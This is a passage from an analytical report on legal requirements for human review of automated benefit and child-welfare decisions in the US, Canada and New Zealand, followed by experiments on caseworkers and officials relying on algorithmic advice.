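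Unemployment insurance shows that a staffing rule alone does little to ensure human review. The Social Security Act has required merit-based personnel standards in state unemployment offices since 1940. It also requires a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal for anyone whose claim the state denies. The Department of Labor has long treated eligibility decisions as work for merit staff, though Congress relaxed the rule for a time during the pandemic. These requirements applied to Michigan when its MiDAS software issued fraud findings that no employee had examined. A merit-staff rule limits which people may do the work, but it does much less to stop an agency from giving that work to software.

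The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 applies to certain computerized matches between federal records and the files of benefit agencies. If a match suggests that someone is not entitled to a benefit, the agency may not cut or refuse the benefit until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found, and given them time to contest it. Verifying income includes checking the amount, whether the person actually had the use of it, and when. An agency's data integrity board can waive verification in limited circumstances.

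Checking the period would have cleared up Rosa's week of overtime, but the Act may not cover a match between a state's benefit files and the same state's wage records. The Act also does not mention a human reviewer, although an agency would probably need a person to ask a woman whether she really had access to her ex-husband's bank account.

### Due process and the hearing officer

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law, and courts treat a benefit that a statute entitles someone to as a kind of property. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. New York City warned welfare recipients and let them object in writing before it stopped their payments, but held a full hearing only afterwards. The Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, because a person wrongly cut off from welfare may have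 nothing to live on while waiting for it.

*Goldberg* also requires timely notice that gives the reasons for the proposed cut. At the hearing, the recipient can speak in person, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. The decision-maker must be impartial, rely only on the evidence and rules presented there, and give reasons for the decision. An official who took part in the original determination cannot judge the appeal.

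The Court's reasons for requiring a spoken hearing assume a human decision-maker, although it did not consider whether a machine could fill that role. It observed that many recipients could not write an effective objection, and that people who speak can adjust their arguments to the points that seem to trouble the listener. This is one of the few places in American benefits law where the legal reasoning includes the value of dealing with a human being.

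Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to extend *Goldberg*'s requirement of a hearing before benefits end to Social Security disability benefits. Courts now weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce an error, how much another safeguard would help, and the burden it would place on the government. An agency therefore cannot assume that every benefit requires a hearing in advance. For Medicaid and SNAP, federal regulations settle most of the question. Medicaid's hearing rules incorporate the *Goldberg* standards by name. A SNAP household that requests a hearing before the notice period ends can generally keep its current benefits until the decision or the end of its certification period. The official who hears a SNAP case cannot be the worker who took the action or that worker's immediate supervisor.

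### An unexplained formula in Idaho

*K.W. v. Armstrong* applied these principles to a formula. Idaho's Medicaid programme gave adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget for their care, which a software tool calculated from an assessment of each person. Some budgets fell sharply. The notices gave the new amount but no usable explanation for the drop, and the state at first resisted disclosing the formula, arguing that it was a trade secret.

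In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the cuts until the state sent adequate notices. In 2016 the trial court held that the tool itself violated due process. The state had built it from a fraction of its past records, because so many were incomplete or wrong, and had not kept testing whether the resulting budgets met people's needs. The right to appeal did not make up for these problems, because people with serious disabilities had no explanation to challenge and no written standard that told them what they had to prove, and many had nobody to help them.

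The ruling does not bind courts in other states, but agencies there can easily apply its lesson. An agency should not send a claimant a number it cannot explain, and training hearing officers will not help if they cannot explain the number either. Arkansas courts stopped the state from using an algorithm to set home-care hours, on the narrower ground that the state had not given proper public notice of the change. A state can therefore lose on procedure before anyone examines whether its formula is sound.

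Neither *Goldberg* nor *K.W.* requires a person to review a case before the agency sends the notice. An agency can let software propose a cut, send an adequate explanation, and rely on the hearing to catch mistakes. This may satisfy the Constitution, but it is a poor way to correct errors. Suppose a tool causes 400 wrongful denials in a year and one person in twenty appeals. Even if the hearing officer gets every appeal right, 380 people still go without the benefit. A reviewer who saw all 400 cases beforehand and caught half the errors would help 200.

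People who do not appeal are also unlikely to be a random sample. They may have moved, misunderstood the letter, or concluded that the computer must be right. Applicants are worse off than recipients because the rule that continues payments during an appeal does not help someone whose payments never started. The Supreme Court has not settled whether applicants have a protected property interest, although many lower courts have held that they do. Even if a hearing officer corrects Rosa's claim, the tool does not change, so it can still flag the next warehouse worker.

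### What federal agencies must do with high-impact AI

Federal departments that decide benefits themselves, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, must also follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, a White House memorandum known as M-25-21. Russell Vought, the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued it in April 2025. The memorandum binds federal agencies as an instruction from the White House, but it creates no rights for the public. It does not cover state governments, so it does not apply to the county hotline or the state SNAP office.

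AI counts as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Vought makes clear that adding a reviewer does not take a use out of this category, as is also true under the EU's AI Act. An agency can avoid the category only by showing that the output is not in fact a principal basis for the decision, which is much the same factual question as in the SCHUFA case.

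The law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* lists seven minimum practices for high-impact uses. They include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, staff training, human oversight and intervention, and access to remedies or appeals. Together, these practices require human oversight but do not require a person to make each decision.

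Agencies had a year to comply, until 3 April 2026, and had to stop using any high-impact AI that fell short. There are two exceptions. A small, time-limited pilot is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The officer can also waive a required practice in writing if following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB and recertify it each year. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver, unless law or government policy prevents it. It must also publish a summary of each decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. According to Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does not what it says*, the presumed uses include the allocation of care in public insurance.

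FedScoop, a trade news site, asked 28 agencies in 2026 what they had done. Some had met the requirements, including the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Labor. Others had reclassified uses or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Reclassification could be a sensible correction after a cautious first count, or it could be an easy way to avoid the duties. Readers can check the published summaries for signs of which it was.

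In April 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services, HHS (2024), published a plan advising state and local agencies on the use of AI in the benefits programmes it funds. HHS described the recommendations as "not mandatory", and the plan rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 and on an OMB memo that M-25-21 replaced. The plan is still useful as advice. HHS treated a tool that recommends an eligibility decision to a caseworker as seriously as one that makes the decision. It also said that managers can cause automation bias by setting a pace that rules out meaningful review or by penalising staff who question the system.

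The plan's risk categories have aged less well. It lists summarising case files among the uses unlikely to affect anyone's rights, on the assumption that someone will read the details after the summary. But a caseworker with forty files may read only the summaries, and if one leaves out a grandmother's offer to take the child, that omission could decide where the child lives.

### New York's deleted definition

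New York came close to a broad human-review law. The New York State Senate's *legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023), usually called the LOADinG Act, would have required "continued and operational meaningful human review" when state agencies used automated decision-making systems to deliver public assistance or in ways that materially affected people's rights, safety or welfare. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2024.

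The act defined meaningful human review as review, oversight and control by people who understand the system's risks, limits and functions, have training in its use, and have the authority to intervene or change the decision. It did not require that reviewers have enough time or access to the underlying evidence, so a well-trained official with full authority might have met the definition while spending thirty seconds on each case. The act's definition of public assistance also excluded federal programmes, even state-administered ones, so SNAP and Medicaid would have fallen under the vaguer provision on rights and welfare.

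None of this is law now, although summaries of the original act still circulate. An amending bill introduced in the New York State Senate (2025) deleted the duty, the definition and the impact assessments before they took effect. Hochul signed it on 14 February 2025, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*. In December 2025 she signed another measure, which requires public bodies to disclose details of their AI use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025). A further amendment, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), repealed that measure's main disclosure provisions less than two months later.

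Two of the remaining provisions matter to a benefit or child-welfare office. The first requires the state to publish an inventory of AI systems that affect the public, and the statute lists benefit eligibility and child welfare as examples. Simple "if this, then that" software is exempt. The second is a labour protection: agencies may not use AI to displace public employees or transfer their existing duties to an AI system. The 2026 amendment extended this protection to counties and cities, which run most of New York's social services.

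If an eligibility worker decides claims today, the second rule prohibits giving that duty to AI. The rule is meant to protect jobs, but for now it may be New York's most effective protection for human decisions. Its gaps are that it covers only existing duties, that the worker may still approve whatever the system recommends, and that it expires on 1 July 2028.

### California and the other states

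California considered a more direct rule in 2026 and dropped it. Senate Bill 1248, also Cabaldon's, would have stopped state agencies from using an automated output as the sole basis for denying a benefit or licence, unless federal or state law expressly allowed it. A human would have had to review any output that pointed towards ineligibility before the agency acted on it. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *State agencies* (2026) notes that the bill would still have let agencies use software to check whether an application met minimum eligibility thresholds. Many benefits are denied because the applicant doesn't meet a threshold, so agencies and claimants could often have disputed whether a denial required human review.

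Several large public-sector unions opposed the bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee held it on 14 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026), and it went no further. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a different bill, SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports. Californians who could lose a benefit because of a machine's recommendation have no equivalent statutory protection.

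California keeps an inventory of high-risk automated systems in state government. More than 200 agencies replied to the first survey, and none reported using or planning such a system. The committee's analyst seems sceptical, and Cabaldon's own example of Medi-Cal makes the result look strange. The definition may partly explain it, because it covers only systems that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to assist or replace a *discretionary* decision. An agency could reason that a program that applies fixed income limits meets neither condition. The survey also went to state agencies, while counties do much of California's welfare work.

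Montana's House Bill 178, enacted in 2025, restricts the use of AI by state and local government and requires a human in a responsible position to review certain AI recommendations and decisions. Its text is the starting point for agencies there. More often, states require inventories and assessments of AI systems. Since 2024, for example, Connecticut has required checks for unlawful discrimination in the AI its agencies use. These checks are useful, but they don't require a person to review a recommendation before it affects a claimant.

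Health insurance is an exception. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, whatever an algorithm recommends. Legislators seem more willing to require a human decision-maker when a licensed profession already claims the decision, whereas eligibility workers are not licensed and have no comparable lobby to defend their judgement.

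### What judges and caseworkers must decide in child welfare

In child welfare, the law's strictest requirements for human decisions apply once a case reaches court. Unless the parents agree to a placement, a state can claim federal foster-care money for a child only if a judge finds that staying at home would be contrary to the child's welfare and that the agency made reasonable efforts to prevent the removal. Federal regulations require judges to make these findings case by case and record them in the court order. A risk score could be part of the evidence but cannot replace the judge's findings. In an emergency, most states let a caseworker or police officer remove a child first, with a court hearing within days. Under the Supreme Court's 1982 decision in *Santosky v. Kramer*, a court needs clear and convincing evidence to end a parent's rights permanently.

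The Indian Child Welfare Act gives Native American children further protection. Before a state court places a Native American child in foster care, a qualified expert witness must testify that staying with the parent is likely to cause the child serious harm. Unlike a score, the witness can be cross-examined.

The Family First Act of 2018 is a rare statute that requires a person to use an assessment tool. When an agency places a child in a residential treatment programme, a trained professional or licensed clinician, normally independent of the agency, must assess the child within 30 days using a validated tool. A court then considers the assessment and has until day 60 to approve or reject the placement. If either step fails, federal funding for the placement stops. The assessor and the judge must each reach their own conclusion.

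The law restricts the choice between ordinary foster homes much less. Caseworkers must prepare a written case plan that aims for a safe, family-like setting close to the parents' home, and a court or review panel must review the case at least every six months. Neither requirement prevents an agency from showing Daniel's caseworker only the top five homes on a ranked list. Another federal rule might help Daniel, though. Within 30 days of a removal, the agency must make diligent efforts to find and notify the child's adult relatives. Daniel's aunt two streets away is missing from the software's database, but the agency must still look for her.

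Federal law requires the least at the hotline, where Maya's score appears. States that take federal child-protection grants must have procedures to screen reports immediately, assess risk and safety, and investigate promptly. The statute does not specify who screens or what tools they may use. Due process does not entitle a family to a hearing before an investigation opens, but an investigator who wants to enter the home generally needs consent, a court order or an emergency.

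No federal statute regulates predictive scores in child welfare, and a 2025 executive order on foster care encourages such tools without setting rules for how staff review them. New York's inventory would list a state agency's screening model but would not control its use. In most places, the requirement that a supervisor decide whether to investigate Maya's family comes from state regulations or county policy. If it is only in county policy, the managers who bought the software can change that policy.

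## Choosing which steps need a person

Laws on automated decisions mostly apply to a decision or a whole system, but an office handles a case in steps. Between Rosa's application and her letter, software may read documents, compare figures, raise a flag, hold a payment and draft the text. Few rules specify which of these steps need a person. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees the EU's own institutions, advises more formal and robust oversight for high-risk processing and accepts lighter approaches elsewhere. That advice is sensible, but a manager with six specialists can't use it alone to decide which steps they should review.

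Putting a person at every step isn't the answer either, because the time a specialist spends approving scanned documents comes out of the time available for denials. Four questions help to sort the steps:

- Does the output change what the person gets or undergoes?
- Can someone undo a mistake before it does harm?
- Does the rule leave room for judgement?
- Will anyone later look at the case afresh?

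An agency can check whether an output changes anything by tracing what would happen to the person if the output were different. Delays and indirect effects both count. For example, a misread pay stub has no effect by itself but can trigger a flag two steps later.

When choosing which steps need a person, whether a mistake can be undone in time is a stricter test than whether it can be appealed. If a family is evicted in January after wrongly losing benefits, back payment in March does not reverse the eviction, and nobody can undo an investigator's visit.

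Some eligibility rules, such as "applicants must be 18", leave no room for judgement, but others, such as "income that is likely to continue", require it. Software can hide that judgement by turning it into a threshold. *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Frota, 2026) describes a Serbian welfare registry that cut off an estimated 22,000 to 27,000 people, often because of bad data. It treated a funeral donation as income and counted cars that their owners had long since sold for scrap. The design also limited social workers' freedom to visit and check, so the people best placed to spot these mistakes could do little about them.

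A reviewer who looks at a case afresh starts from the evidence, has the power to reach a different result, and does not wait for the affected person to complain. A supervisor who signs a denial that a specialist drafted from a flag has not looked at the case afresh.

If an output changes nothing for the person it concerns, directly or through a later step, testing and occasional sample checks are enough. If it does, and a mistake would be hard to undo or the rule needs judgement, a staff member should review the output before it takes effect. However, if someone is certain to look at the case afresh before any harm is done, the agency should protect that later review instead of adding an earlier one.

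### Canada's impact levels

Canada has an official method for grading automated systems, but it grades each system as a whole, not each step. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the provinces, which run child welfare, or to the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the Canada Child Benefit. According to *SCITUS* (2026), the government last amended the directive in June 2025, and existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply.

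A system covered by Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making stays covered when an officer is added to the process. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes in that scope scores, summaries and recommendations that an officer sees before deciding. It excludes software that only applies clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age.

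A department grades its system with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. If the safeguard score is at least 80 percent of its maximum, the tool takes 15 percent off the risk score. The resulting risk score, as a percentage of its maximum, determines the system's level: up to 25 percent is Level I, up to 50 is Level II, up to 75 is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

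The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the 2025 amendments, keeps the 2023 text's rule that a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. At those levels, the department must also define how people take part along the way, and people must review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. At Levels I and II, the system can decide without direct human involvement, although people take part in quality assurance and can override it.

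The 15 percent deduction can move a system below that line. A benefit tool with 90 risk points scores 53 percent, which is Level III. With good safeguards, its score falls to 76.5 points, or 45 percent, and a person no longer has to make the final decision. A department earns safeguard points for measures such as consultations, audit trails and privacy assessments. These are worth having, but they don't make a wrongly refused benefit less serious for the claimant.

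The weights are also odd if the aim is to decide where people are needed. Questions about the system's impact carry at most 52 points, slightly fewer than the 55 for questions about its data. Staff who do not know an answer are told to choose the option with the lowest score, so a department that knows little about its system may get a lower level.

An example from unemployment benefits shows what a grade can miss. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that sorts the roughly 300,000 recalculations of ended or dormant claims each year. The model predicts whether each recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that the department can close the ones where it expects no change. The department graded the system Level I, using an older version of the questionnaire, so no person has to look at a case before it closes.

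The department reports that the model identifies "no change" claims accurately 90 percent of the time. If that means nine in ten closures are right, 1,000 of every 10,000 are wrong, and some of those claimants are owed money. Agents make random spot checks, and an officer does the recalculation if the claimant asks. But a claimant who doesn't know that a recalculation was pending has no reason to ask, so most wrong closures will probably stand. The department gave the same paragraph about reducing workload to justify both its answer on how reversible the effects are and its answer on how they affect people's rights.

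An officer need not check every closure. The claims were in a backlog, and no one would have been paid if they had stayed there. The agency could reasonably close most of them without review if it checked a larger random sample and published a count of the underpayments it found. The grade is useful as a minimum, and it makes departments publish their reasoning, but the agency still has to go through the steps one by one to decide which need a person.

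### New Zealand's Standard

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, which pays the country's benefits, introduced its Automated Decision-Making Standard in 2022 and reviewed it in 2026. Instead of using levels, the ministry applies the standard to decisions made with "no substantial human involvement" that could affect someone's entitlement, obligations or sanctions. *About MSD’s Automated Decision-Making Standard* requires staff to assess accuracy, reliability, bias and discrimination before launch, and to monitor the results afterwards.

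If the ministry cannot remove or sufficiently reduce bias, it must add substantial human involvement. If monitoring finds a problem, the ministry must correct it or add people. When someone challenges a decision, human reviewers must be able to correct it and to look beyond the part that the software handled. Many appeal systems don't allow reviewers to look further. A reviewer who can only check the figure would confirm that Rosa earned an extra $310 without asking whether she will earn it again.

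Canada's method is based on how serious a decision is, while New Zealand's is based mostly on whether the automation works. Under the Standard, the ministry can automate even a discretionary decision once the manager accountable for the process has dealt with the legal risks or accepted them. The Standard doesn't cover processes with substantial human involvement, but it doesn't define "substantial" either. Under a loose reading, a hurried clerk's involvement could count as substantial, and claimants would lose the Standard's safeguards.

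The ministry can now automate much more. The Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act received assent on 4 June 2026, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026). 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) quotes a power to approve automated systems to make "any decision" under specified provisions, "with appropriate safeguards". The ministry said the changes would not involve generative AI.

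### Machines may approve, only people may deny

Many agencies follow a simpler rule that lets software approve cases but leaves refusals to a person. New Zealand's ministry told RNZ (2025), the public broadcaster, that it planned to let software renew Jobseeker Support, and that a staff member would make any decision not to renew. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, applies the rule to visitors. According to its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the department's tools approve eligibility in routine cases and never refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. Neither the Standard nor Canada's levels include this rule, so it depends on the agencies' own promises.

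The rule saves time on the cases least open to dispute. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that eligibility checks on simple files became 87 percent faster, although an officer still does the security checks and makes the final decision. A wrong denial can also do more harm, such as leaving a family without food that week, whereas a wrong approval mainly costs the agency money.

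Benefits agencies often ask for overpayments back. If software misses a part-time job and approves a household for $60 a month too much, after ten months the household owes $600 that it has already spent. SNAP offices generally have to seek repayment even when the mistake was their own. An approval can also be a partial denial. If Rosa should get $190 a month and software approves her for $90, she loses $100 a month without any person having refused her anything. When choosing which steps need a person, an agency should treat any award below what the claimant's own figures would give as a denial.

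Frota would go further and require every entitlement decision to be made by a person, who may use predictions, because a probabilistic tool inherently produces errors. This would also rule out approvals made by prediction alone. That seems too strict for renewals at the full amount, where the claimant gets a quicker answer and staff can check a sample, but it is right for any decision that reduces an award.

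Letting software approve the easy cases can make staff more suspicious of the remaining applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply and staff would refuse 150 of them. Software approves 600 easy cases, all correctly, and staff review the other 400. They now refuse 37.5 percent of the files they see instead of 15 percent, though the applicants are the same people. Staff who have come to expect problems then review the 250 people who should be approved. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* raises this concern about visa officers who know a file's risk tier, but offers no measurements.

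*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that IRCC withholds from officers both the rules of its visa triage system and the system's analysis of each file. When a file needs a full eligibility review, an officer may still guess that the software did not approve it. As a check on the system, IRCC also selects some applications that the software would have approved and sends them for full human review. If an agency mixes such files into the ordinary queue without marking them, officers can't be sure that a file reached them because the software did not approve it.

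The rule doesn't work at a child-abuse hotline, because neither answer is safe. Closing the report about Maya spares her mother an investigation but may leave a hungry child without help.

### When routing decides the case

Agencies can easily leave routing off their list of decisions because it looks like clerical work. IRCC describes sorting applications into bins as a way to assign them to officers "without making any decisions or recommendations". But the Canadian scope guide covers triage by machine-defined criteria, even when an officer decides every case afterwards. The guide is right to include it, for much the same reason that the EU's Court of Justice, in the SCHUFA case, treated a credit score as a decision in itself when lenders relied heavily on it.

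Suppose a benefit office receives 100 claims a day and can process 90. If staff work in order of arrival, after 20 working days the backlog is 200 claims and everyone waits about two days longer. If they always take the claims that software ranks highest, most people notice no delay, but the 200 lowest-ranked claims are still waiting, and staff will not reach them until fewer claims come in. By following the ranking, the office has in effect refused those people without a letter, a reason or anything to appeal against. It would prevent this by setting a time limit after which a claim goes to a specialist, whatever its rank.

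A delay can harm applicants even if they are eventually approved. Das and colleagues compared the official assessment of Canada's visa triage, which rated its effect on rights as "little to no impact", with applicants' discussions on Reddit. One applicant was pregnant and needed her parents with her before her November due date. Such posts show why anyone assessing a queue has to consider what people are waiting for, although they are not a representative sample and cannot establish that the triage software caused any particular delay.

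A hotline report that software screens out never enters a queue. The child doesn't know the report exists, and the teacher who made it may never hear what happened, so an appeal is very unlikely.

### A benefit claim and a hotline report, step by step

The table follows Rosa's application and the report about Maya. It assumes the agency could automate every step, although SNAP agencies cannot automate the final approval.

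| Step | Changes what the person gets or undergoes? | Can someone undo a mistake in time? | Room for judgement? | Fresh look later? | Where the person belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rosa:** reading pay stubs | Only through later steps | Yes, if a specialist opens the stub | Very little | Only if something raises a flag | Not here; staff check samples, including unflagged claims |
| Flagging the $310 gap | Yes, it can lead to a hold | Yes, before any hold starts | Yes: will the overtime continue? | Yes, by the specialist | At the next step, with the pay stubs in view |
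| Holding payment until documents arrive | Yes, she gets nothing meanwhile | No, later payment doesn't buy this week's food | Yes: is the gap worth a delay? | Only after the harm | Before the hold starts |
| Approving the full amount | Yes | Usually, though an error may become a debt | Little, if the documents agree | Months later, at renewal | Samples would do, but SNAP law requires a merit employee |
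| Denying, or approving less | Yes | Often not | Yes, in most disputed cases | Only if she appeals | Before the decision takes effect |
| **Maya:** linking the call to family records | Through the score | Yes, if the screener checks names and birth dates | Yes, when records are similar | Unlikely, as later staff rely on the link | Here; the screener confirms the match |
| Scoring the report | Yes, if the supervisor relies on it | Yes, until the supervisor acts | Yes, and the score ignores the teacher's account | Yes, if the supervisor reads that account | At the supervisor's decision |
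| Ordering the queue | Yes, she may wait longer | No, if she is in immediate danger | Yes | Only when her turn comes | On arrival; a screener reads every report for urgency |
| Screening the report out | Yes, no help comes | No | Yes | Only if someone calls again | Before closure, every time |
| Opening an investigation | Yes, for the whole family | No, the visit has happened | Yes | Yes, by the investigator, but too late to prevent the visit | Before anyone is sent |

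Rosa's samples have to include unflagged claims because a pay stub that software misreads in her favour may surface only later, as a debt.

In a case like Maya's, a county with too few supervisors should review the reports it screens out at least as carefully as the investigations it opens, though complaints from families might tempt it to review only the investigations. An investigator who visits the home can discover that the supervisor was wrong to send anyone, but if the county closes the report, it may learn of its mistake only when another teacher phones.

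## What experiments show about people who review machine advice

Having a specialist review the flag before a denial helps Rosa only if the specialist notices when the flag is wrong. Researchers test this by giving people advice that the researchers know is right or wrong and recording what people do with it. The results conflict, partly because the experiments use the same name for different measurements.

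### What would prove automation bias

A high rate of agreement with a tool proves nothing by itself, as the earlier example of two offices with the same rate showed. Mistakes among the flags that specialists accepted aren't enough evidence either, because the specialists might have made the same mistakes without the tool.

A proper test of automation bias needs advice that the researchers know to be wrong, and a comparison group that handles the same cases without the advice. Suppose 50 out of 100 specialists deny a claim like Rosa's when it has a wrong flag, and 20 out of another 100 deny the same claim when it has no flag. The flag then accounts for only 30 of the 50 denials. The other 20 probably come from a confusing pay stub or a difficult rule, and training on the rule would prevent more of them than a warning about AI would.

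Experiments should also randomly assign which reviewers see the flag. In a real caseload, the claims that software gets wrong tend to be unusual, and people get those wrong too. Comparing wrongly flagged claims with correctly flagged ones would therefore overstate how many of the reviewers' errors the wrong flags cause.

### A trial with SNAP caseworkers

The experiment closest to Rosa's case meets all these conditions. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, such as whether a client over 60 can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment (yes). The researchers based the questions on frequent errors in federal quality-control data, and two SNAP auditors confirmed each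 answer.

A control group of 31 caseworkers, chosen at random, saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers collected these suggestions in advance from OpenAI's GPT-4o models. For each question, they picked the most helpful right answer and, where they had one, the most plausible wrong answer. This let them set the accuracy of each caseworker's "chatbot" anywhere from 53 to 100 percent. Because they controlled the accuracy, the results don't depend on how good a particular model was in 2025 and remain useful as chatbots improve.

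| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Average score | Gain over control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% | – |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% | 8 points |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% | 24 points |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% | 27 points |

The questions were meant to be hard, and guessing would have scored 20 to 25 percent, so a control score of 49 percent is less alarming than it looks. Even the poor chatbots helped on average.

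That average doesn't show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy. On the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion, the control group was right 38 percent of the time. A wrong suggestion cut this by 18 points, to about the level of guessing, which means caseworkers caught roughly one wrong suggestion in five.

Wrong chatbot suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, which the control group got right at least three-quarters of the time. Caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion got only about 30 percent of these right, which the researchers describe as a drop of roughly two-thirds. Most of these caseworkers would have answered correctly without the suggestion. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but wrong suggestions also lowered accuracy on the medium and hard questions.

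On easy questions, a right suggestion from the chatbot raised accuracy from 75 to 85 percent, while a wrong one lowered it to about 30. With 10 points to gain and 45 to lose, a chatbot that comments on every question would have to be right roughly 82 percent of the time on easy ones to avoid lowering accuracy. On hard questions, a right suggestion raised accuracy from 22 to 68 percent, so even a fairly poor chatbot would help. An office might do better with a tool that staff consult when they are stuck than with one that puts a suggestion on every screen.

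### Good advice that nobody used

Caseworkers also rejected much of the chatbot's good advice. Their scores rose in step with the chatbot's accuracy until it reached around 80 percent, then lagged behind, with a large gap above 90 percent. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers scored only 65 percent even when all the chatbot's suggestions were correct.

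Gosciak and colleagues attribute the plateau to a lack of trust, which is probably right but incomplete. The caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The caseworkers reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions, and their agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. A caseworker who follows most suggestions from any chatbot will accept too many wrong ones from a poor chatbot and reject too many right ones from an excellent one. Telling staff to trust the tool more, or less, would reduce one of these errors but increase the other.

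Years of experience made little difference to scores. The median time per question was about the same with the suggestions (37 seconds) as without them (38 seconds).

The trial has limits that matter for a benefit office. Its caseworkers advise clients on a dozen or more programmes and do not decide claims. A county eligibility specialist works with fewer programmes, gets more training on SNAP, and would probably catch more errors. The researchers also asked participants not to use Google, chatbots or other outside help, whereas a specialist can look up the rule.

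Other features make the test easier than real work. In a multiple-choice question, the right answer is on the screen even when the suggestion is wrong, so a caseworker who doubts the suggestion can still choose it. Real questions are also messier. The company Nava, whose chatbot inspired the trial, employs one of the researchers in its research arm. A Nava tool answered 85 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly but only 76 percent of the same questions in open form.

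About 37 percent of participants failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues reasonably kept them in the main analysis because real caseworkers get distracted too. Excluding them did not change the direction of the results.

### Dutch experiments on algorithms and stereotypes

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people defer to an algorithm more than they defer to a human expert. Participants had to make a decision about teachers. They saw a prediction of how a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had.

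Neither the first experiment, with 605 people, nor the second, with 904, found that participants deferred more to the algorithm than to a human expert. The second also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants more readily followed a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, was no stronger for the algorithm than for the human expert. Participants seem to have used advice from either source as permission to act on a stereotype.

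The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. Like the earlier participants, they didn't favour the algorithm, but this time there was no sign of selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had recently become more alert to discrimination because of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. That is plausible but untested. The civil servants may also have guessed the purpose of a survey about teachers' ethnicity, or the earlier result may have been partly due to chance. An agency should check whether its own staff are as careful as these officials before relying on them to be.

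These experiments make it unlikely that officials give a prediction much extra weight simply because a computer made it, at least when they also see contrary evidence. They don't show that automation bias is rare among officials, because every participant saw a prediction from either an algorithm or an expert, and no comparison group decided without one. If participants deferred too much to both, the results would still show no automation bias.

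The failed replication also doesn't rule out selective adherence in general. In a 2023 experiment, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found that Dutch police officers trusted AI recommendations more when these confirmed their professional judgement. This is different from favouring advice that confirms an ethnic stereotype, and it may even be sensible when the officer is good at the job. But a reviewer who accepts advice mainly when it agrees with a first impression does little to catch errors in either the advice or the impression.

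### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory tool

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, studied what happens when the tool discriminates. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either for a job or for a loan.

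The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals earned more if a person they picked had done well. Some professionals decided alone, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers explicitly told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

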